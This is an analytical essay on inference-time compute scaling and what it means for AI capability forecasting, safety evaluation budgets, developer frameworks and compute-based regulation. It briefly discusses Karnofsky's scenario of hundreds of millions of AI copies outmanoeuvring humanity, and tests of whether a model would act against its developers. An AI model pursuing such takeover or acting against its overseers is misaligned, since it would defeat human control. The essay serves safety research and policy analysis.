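The model that completes ten-hour tasks costs ten times as much per task as the original, but its cost relative to a person's is the same. Developers could repeat that improvement without making AI more expensive than people. If each doubling of task length instead raised the relative cost tenfold, hiring a person would be cheaper after two doublings.

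The example also shows why an equal-cost test has to compare the models on the same task. If the original model fails a ten-hour task even with $50, a new model that completes it for $50 is a real improvement. Comparing only their average costs would hide this.

Greenblatt expects a model's costs to grow in line with a person's up to some length of task, after which extra compute brings worse returns. For example, on work that is easy to check, doubling the time horizon might take eight times the compute, making the model four times as expensive relative to a person. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks at about the same relative cost, but thinks the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably relied on spending much more. His charts use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence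 of which kind of progress was more common.

Ord replied with METR's data on cost and time horizon. On short tasks, some models did even better than Greenblatt assumed, with their time horizons growing as the fifth power of compute or faster. But newer models did not beat older ones at every budget. Apart from o1-preview, which did worse throughout, the curves for OpenAI's models crossed, so each was cheaper for some task lengths and more expensive for others. Ord also noticed that the cost per hour of human work could rise even at the point of best value, which would be a real increase in relative cost.

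Greenblatt answered that METR's curves do not show the best a model can do at each budget, because they come from cutting off agents that were working towards a larger one. An agent that leaves an essential part of the task until near the end will look useless if testers stop it halfway, although it might have finished had it known the limit. GPT-5 worked roughly this way. The objection weakens Ord's evidence but does not establish Greenblatt's view, because better low-budget tests could also show rising relative costs. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested checking whether inference costs were doubling faster than time horizons. That would be a useful test if testers told the agents their budgets in advance.

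### A step or a steeper slope

On a broad index of benchmarks, o3 does not stand well above the results before and after it, as it should if it had been a large one-off jump. Epoch AI found that its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason at length, compared with 6 for other models. o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and o3 scored 147.1 when OpenAI released it in April 2025. The rise of 4.4 points in four months is close to the 4.7 expected at 14 points a year. The o3 that OpenAI released was not the version that ARC Prize had tested in December, but the comparison suggests that the ARC-AGI result exaggerated how abruptly o3's general ability had improved.

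The acceleration also may not have begun with o1. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 on its own index, five months before o1's release, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons. Labs may already have been using reinforcement learning to make models better at programming. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may be smaller on tasks where answers are hard to check.

METR (2026) estimated that time horizons at a 50% success rate doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year so far and 185 days for 2024. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might already have produced an 8-hour horizon. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, according to METR figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo,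 2025). Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps.

Progress has since sped up further. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. They put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already measured growth of about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. METR's estimate showed no sign of this slowdown by November 2026. That also counts against Ord's expectation of slower progress, though better pretraining and algorithms could be offsetting the costs he described.

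The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Equal multiplications of the horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so at Greenblatt's doubling time for 2024, their horizon would have risen from about 15 minutes to 30 between March and September 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up around o1 may come from how easy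 it is to progress within the 2-to-30-minute range. This doesn't explain the faster growth since then, because the best models' horizons are now far above 30 minutes.

Mowshowitz had allowed for one way progress might keep its pace, which was for AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found evidence of this at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

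In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the 2024 acceleration on Epoch's index appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company's progress therefore sped up once, and another possible explanation is that Anthropic may have made the same gain from training models to reason a year later. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

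## Whether longer thinking gives more warning or less

Longer thinking often makes a capability available at a very high price first, and the price then falls. While the price is still high, people could spot a dangerous capability and prepare for it, but only if someone pays for an equally expensive test and shares the result.

### Testing today's model to predict the next one

The simplest argument that longer thinking gives more warning appeared on LessWrong soon after OpenAI released o1. If extra test-time compute can stand in for extra training, testers can preview the next model by giving the current one 100 times its usual compute. If the current model still can't design a biological weapon, its successor shouldn't be able to at ordinary compute. Testers would also be working with a model they already know, instead of a new one that hasn't yet had any safety training.

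How well testers can preview future models by giving a current model more inference compute depends on how much pretraining that inference can replace. Ord estimated that one order of magnitude more inference is often equivalent to 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pretraining. At that rate, testers could use 100 times the inference to preview a successor with 10 to 100 times the training. To be sure of previewing one with 100 times the training, they might need 10,000 times the inference.

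One commenter objected that no amount of inference would let GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, solve AIME problems. The proponent answered that nobody had trained GPT-2 to reason at length. This is a major concession, because it means the preview can miss whatever a new kind of training adds. By Greenblatt's extrapolation, GPT-4o would have needed roughly 700 times as many tokens as o3 to score somewhat below it on ARC-AGI. A tester who stopped GPT-4o at 100 times as many tokens would have wrongly concluded that o3 would fail.

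Long reasoning may also stop helping. Another commenter compared a model to a person who has worked on a problem for 20 years without success. If a more capable person could solve it in a month, another 20 years probably won't help. The proponent thought the comparison was unfair because gains follow the logarithm of compute, so doubling the time is a small step. A fairer question is whether someone who fails after 100 months could succeed after 10,000, but no one lives long enough to test that. If models reach a plateau, one model's failure on a test is little evidence that its successor will fail, because the successor's plateau may be higher.

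Even a perfect preview shows only what the successor can do with ordinary compute. Anyone who gives the successor 100 times as much goes beyond what the testers have seen, so the testers would have to repeat the expensive test on every new model.

Several commenters also doubted that testers could measure the abilities that matter, since benchmark scores don't reliably show whether a model could help build a weapon. The proponent replied that weapon design is a search problem, in which a model proposes designs and someone checks them in simulation. That is plausible for hacking, where testers can see whether an attack works on an isolated network. But nobody can safely confirm that a new pathogen would spread, and giving a model 100 times the compute to see whether it would act against its developers could itself be dangerous. Previewing abilities with extra compute is therefore much more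 useful for hacking than for biology or loss of control.

More warning in this sense doesn't mean more time overall, because longer thinking brings forward the first, expensive version of a capability, and the whole sequence may therefore start earlier. One commenter expected that AI systems able to improve themselves would still do so within months.

### What high prices delay

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt criticised the ARC-AGI prize for limiting runtime compute too tightly. He wrote that if a method can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour, it will probably cost far less within a few years. A test with a high spending limit would reveal the ability early.

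This argument depends on costs falling and on someone paying to use an ability while it is still expensive. The second is less certain. No business would spend ten times a person's wage on the same work, so ordinary commercial use won't reveal an ability at this stage, and testers have to look for it.

High prices also limit how widely anyone can use a new model. Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) started from Holden Karnofsky's scenario in which the developer of the first human-level AI uses its training hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year, and together they outmanoeuvre humanity. Kidd thought this much less plausible if the first such systems cost as much to run as o3 did at its most expensive setting, about $3,000 a task. He guessed that leading models would cost around 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected.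 A 1,000-fold increase in cost would cut devrandom's 1.2 million copies of Llama 3 to 1,200.

But Kidd also estimated that inference costs fall about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold cost barrier would last only three years. Ord similarly thinks there may be an initial period in which human-level AI costs more than the people it could replace. If so, researchers could study the AI and show it to political leaders before it changed the economy.

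This argument doesn't apply well to harms that need only a few successful runs. An attacker looking for one way into a power company's network doesn't need a million copies of a model. Kidd thought high running costs would stop most terrorist groups from getting much out of a stolen model. Ord agrees that high costs make theft less attractive to someone who wants to run a model at scale. But he adds that someone who wants help with a few tasks, such as making a biological weapon, could choose from more models, since extra inference can make weaker ones capable enough.

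### Tests that cost less than $100

In *RL for LLMs*, Noam Brown (2026), a researcher at OpenAI, calls current safety evaluations "broken". Brown says developers typically run them on budgets below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million, five orders of magnitude more. Even AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs, which greatly lengthened models' time horizons, cost less than $60 each.

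Testing also takes time. By Brown's account, o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes. OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and scaffolds now keep models working for days or weeks. If a model can work for a month, testers have to run it for a month to know for sure what it can do in that time. They can save time by running many attempts in parallel, but Brown notes that this uses compute less efficiently. So nobody can be confident about the upper limit of a current model's abilities.

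He proposes that testers plot results against compute and project the curve to untested budgets. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, he also calls for safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. A projection is much better than a single score, but five orders of magnitude is a long way to project. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time at $100 and gains 8 points with each tenfold increase in spending. A straight line predicts 50% at $10 million. If the curve flattens at $10,000, the true figure is 26%. The curve could also steepen, as Jones's curves for Hex did after a flat start. A few runs at $10,000 or $100,000 would help testers tell these cases apart.

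The choice of token budget can also affect whether a model appears to cross a safety threshold. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, a newsletter article, discusses a chart of OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking. GPT-5.5's curve began to flatten shortly after 100,000 output tokens. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol's curve was still rising at the largest budget shown, where it was just below Anthropic's Mythos 5. The article raises the suspicion that a company could choose a budget that keeps its model under a threshold, but does not claim to know whether OpenAI did so. Because OpenAI published Sol's whole curve, outsiders could at least see that it hadn't levelled off.

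Brown also argues that longer thinking gives more warning. He calls large-scale test-time compute "a window into the future" and wants people to use the time it gives them to prepare. He complains that developers' tests are too small to provide this early view.

### Illustration: a capability that costs $10 million

Suppose a new model can carry out a dangerous task, but only if the user spends $10 million running it. Its developer tests it only up to $1,000. A state can spend $10 million, a company $1 million and an individual $10,000. These budgets are invented.

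Brown's slides suggest that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold drop. Kidd's slower case is a tenfold drop. The wait in years is log(10,000,000 ÷ budget) ÷ log(the factor by which the price falls each year).

| Who pays | Budget for the task | Wait at a 10,000-fold annual fall | Wait at a tenfold annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | $10 million | None | None |
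| Company | $1 million | 3 months | 1 year |
| Individual | $10,000 | 9 months | 3 years |
| Developer's test | $1,000 | 1 year | 4 years |

In both cases the developer notices last. If it had paid for one $10 million test before release, it would have known about the danger from the start. Everyone would then have had at least 3 to 12 months before companies could afford the capability, and 9 months to 3 years before individuals could. A state could still use it on the day of release, so the amount of warning before states can use it depends on how long before release the developer runs the test.

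Brown offers his figure only as a possibility. Epoch AI's figures suggest a fall of only about fourfold a year, though they are for training and may not apply to the cost of running a model. At that rate, the $1,000 test would take more than six and a half years to catch up. Much of any fall also comes from new models that do the same work with less compute, so the first $1,000 test to detect the capability would probably be run on a successor model.

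The illustration also treats the capability as all or nothing. If the model succeeded occasionally at $1,000, testers who repeated the test or extrapolated the model's performance curve could notice the capability much sooner.

### When the expensive stage stays inside the lab

A lab may have good reasons to keep an expensive model to itself. In a comment on Kidd's post, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next one. When o1 reaches the right answer after many wrong turns, the lab can delete the wrong turns and train a new model on the clean solution, so that the new model finds such answers more directly. If a model costs 1,000 times too much to sell, the lab can keep training until a better one costs 100 times too much, then 10 times, and then is cheap enough to sell, and outsiders might never see the models in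 between.

This would remove the stage that the argument for more warning depends on. The cost might fall over many steps inside the lab, but the public would see a single release that was both capable and cheap.

The best precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google DeepMind trained in 2017 and that Ord's essay for Forethought describes. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using search to improve its moves. It then trained its network to predict the moves that search had found, and the improved network guided the next round of search. After 40 days the program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, against the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had therefore made a lot of ability available with little compute, though the program was still far weaker without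 search.

Go, like Hex, has exact rules and a clear winner, and gwern doubted that the method would carry over to work whose results can't be reliably checked. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no lab had yet been seen to use this repeated process successfully on language models, which should give people pause. OpenAI's release of o1-pro, an expensive version of o1, surprised gwern. So labs don't always hide the expensive stage, but outsiders depend on labs choosing to release it.

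Ord points out that the EU's AI rules require oversight only once a company places a model on the EU market. Voluntary disclosure can come earlier. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes such disclosure more routine. It commits the company to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than its earlier models. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so weak testing could still delay the warning.

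### Rules that count training compute

Some laws identify potentially dangerous models by the computation used to train them, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Longer thinking weakens the link between training computation and what a model can do.

Ord gives a rule of thumb in which each order of magnitude of extra inference counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining. Using 10,000 times the usual inference is four orders of magnitude, which counts as 2.8 of pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds, might then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, well above both. Few people could afford this for everything, but someone could do it for a handful of important tasks, and a regulator watching training runs would see no sign of it.

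In practice, many methods plateau long before 10,000 times the compute, and going further takes substantial research. In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach, but in the October version he wrote only that it complicates the approach. The later view seems more accurate, because the most capable models will probably still be ones trained with a lot of compute, and they also benefit from longer thinking.

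One remedy he considers is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. Another is to regulate models by what they can do when tested with a large inference budget. He thinks the EU's law would allow this but California's would not. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to account for inference compute.

### What the developers' own frameworks require

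The main developers have published frameworks that describe how they test for dangerous abilities. None of their rules for assessing risk sets a minimum number of tokens or dollars for these tests.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem. The company says it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests, and it acknowledges that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities. It also sets alert thresholds below its danger levels to leave a safety margin. That margin can make up for a small test budget only if it is larger than the improvement an attacker could get with a bigger budget.

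OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This is a sensible response to limited testing, but it doesn't show how far above the lower bound the model's ability might be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning allow more frequent releases, so the company needs tests it can run quickly, with deeper checks from time to time. There is therefore pressure to test faster even though models can now work for much longer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the changes, notes that the document does not discuss the details of those tests.

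Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons based on what a well-resourced team could do, for example one with "millions of dollars available". It doesn't specify how much testers should spend to imitate such a team. The policy's threshold for automated AI research has two parts. One applies only if models could replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A model that could do the same work at 100 times the cost would not meet that condition, although it would be the kind of early sign Greenblatt had in mind. The other part, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, has no cost limit.

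It is also unclear when extra compute makes an existing model different enough to test again. In February 2026 Google released a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends more compute on hard problems. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Google had published no safety report despite a dramatic jump in capability. He argued that companies that disclose nothing should face the same scrutiny as others. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google replied that its framework didn't require a report for the new version, but it had done additional safety testing and would share the results.

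Google's current framework, published two months later, could lead to the same dispute. A later version of a model needs a full reassessment only if its performance has materially increased and Google believes the increase could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Google checks for such increases when it finishes a round of post-training. If it gave an unchanged model 100 times the compute, no new round of training would prompt that check. OpenAI faces a similar question with GPT-5.5 Pro. *GPT-5.5 The System Card* says the Pro version is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with vastly more compute. OpenAI tests it separately only in particular areas.

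### The surprise over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview surprised many people in 2026 with its ability to find and exploit software flaws. If earlier models could have done the same on a larger budget, low test budgets would help explain the surprise. According to *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, some OpenAI researchers make a similar claim, that GPT-5.5 can match Mythos if it runs for longer. The ExploitBench chart gives this claim little support, since GPT-5.5's curve flattened early.

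Other explanations have more evidence behind them. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later found that the final version was substantially more capable. Testing the early version with a larger budget might not have revealed what further development would add. Scaffolds also mattered. Firefox's developers once dismissed AI bug reports as worthless but later fixed many serious flaws that AI had found, partly because of a scaffold they built themselves. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, had a budget of only about $15 million, which would have limited its staff as well as the compute it could buy.

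Low test-time budgets may still have contributed. Testers could check this by giving an older model the same scaffold and spending as Mythos Preview and counting how many of the same flaws it finds.
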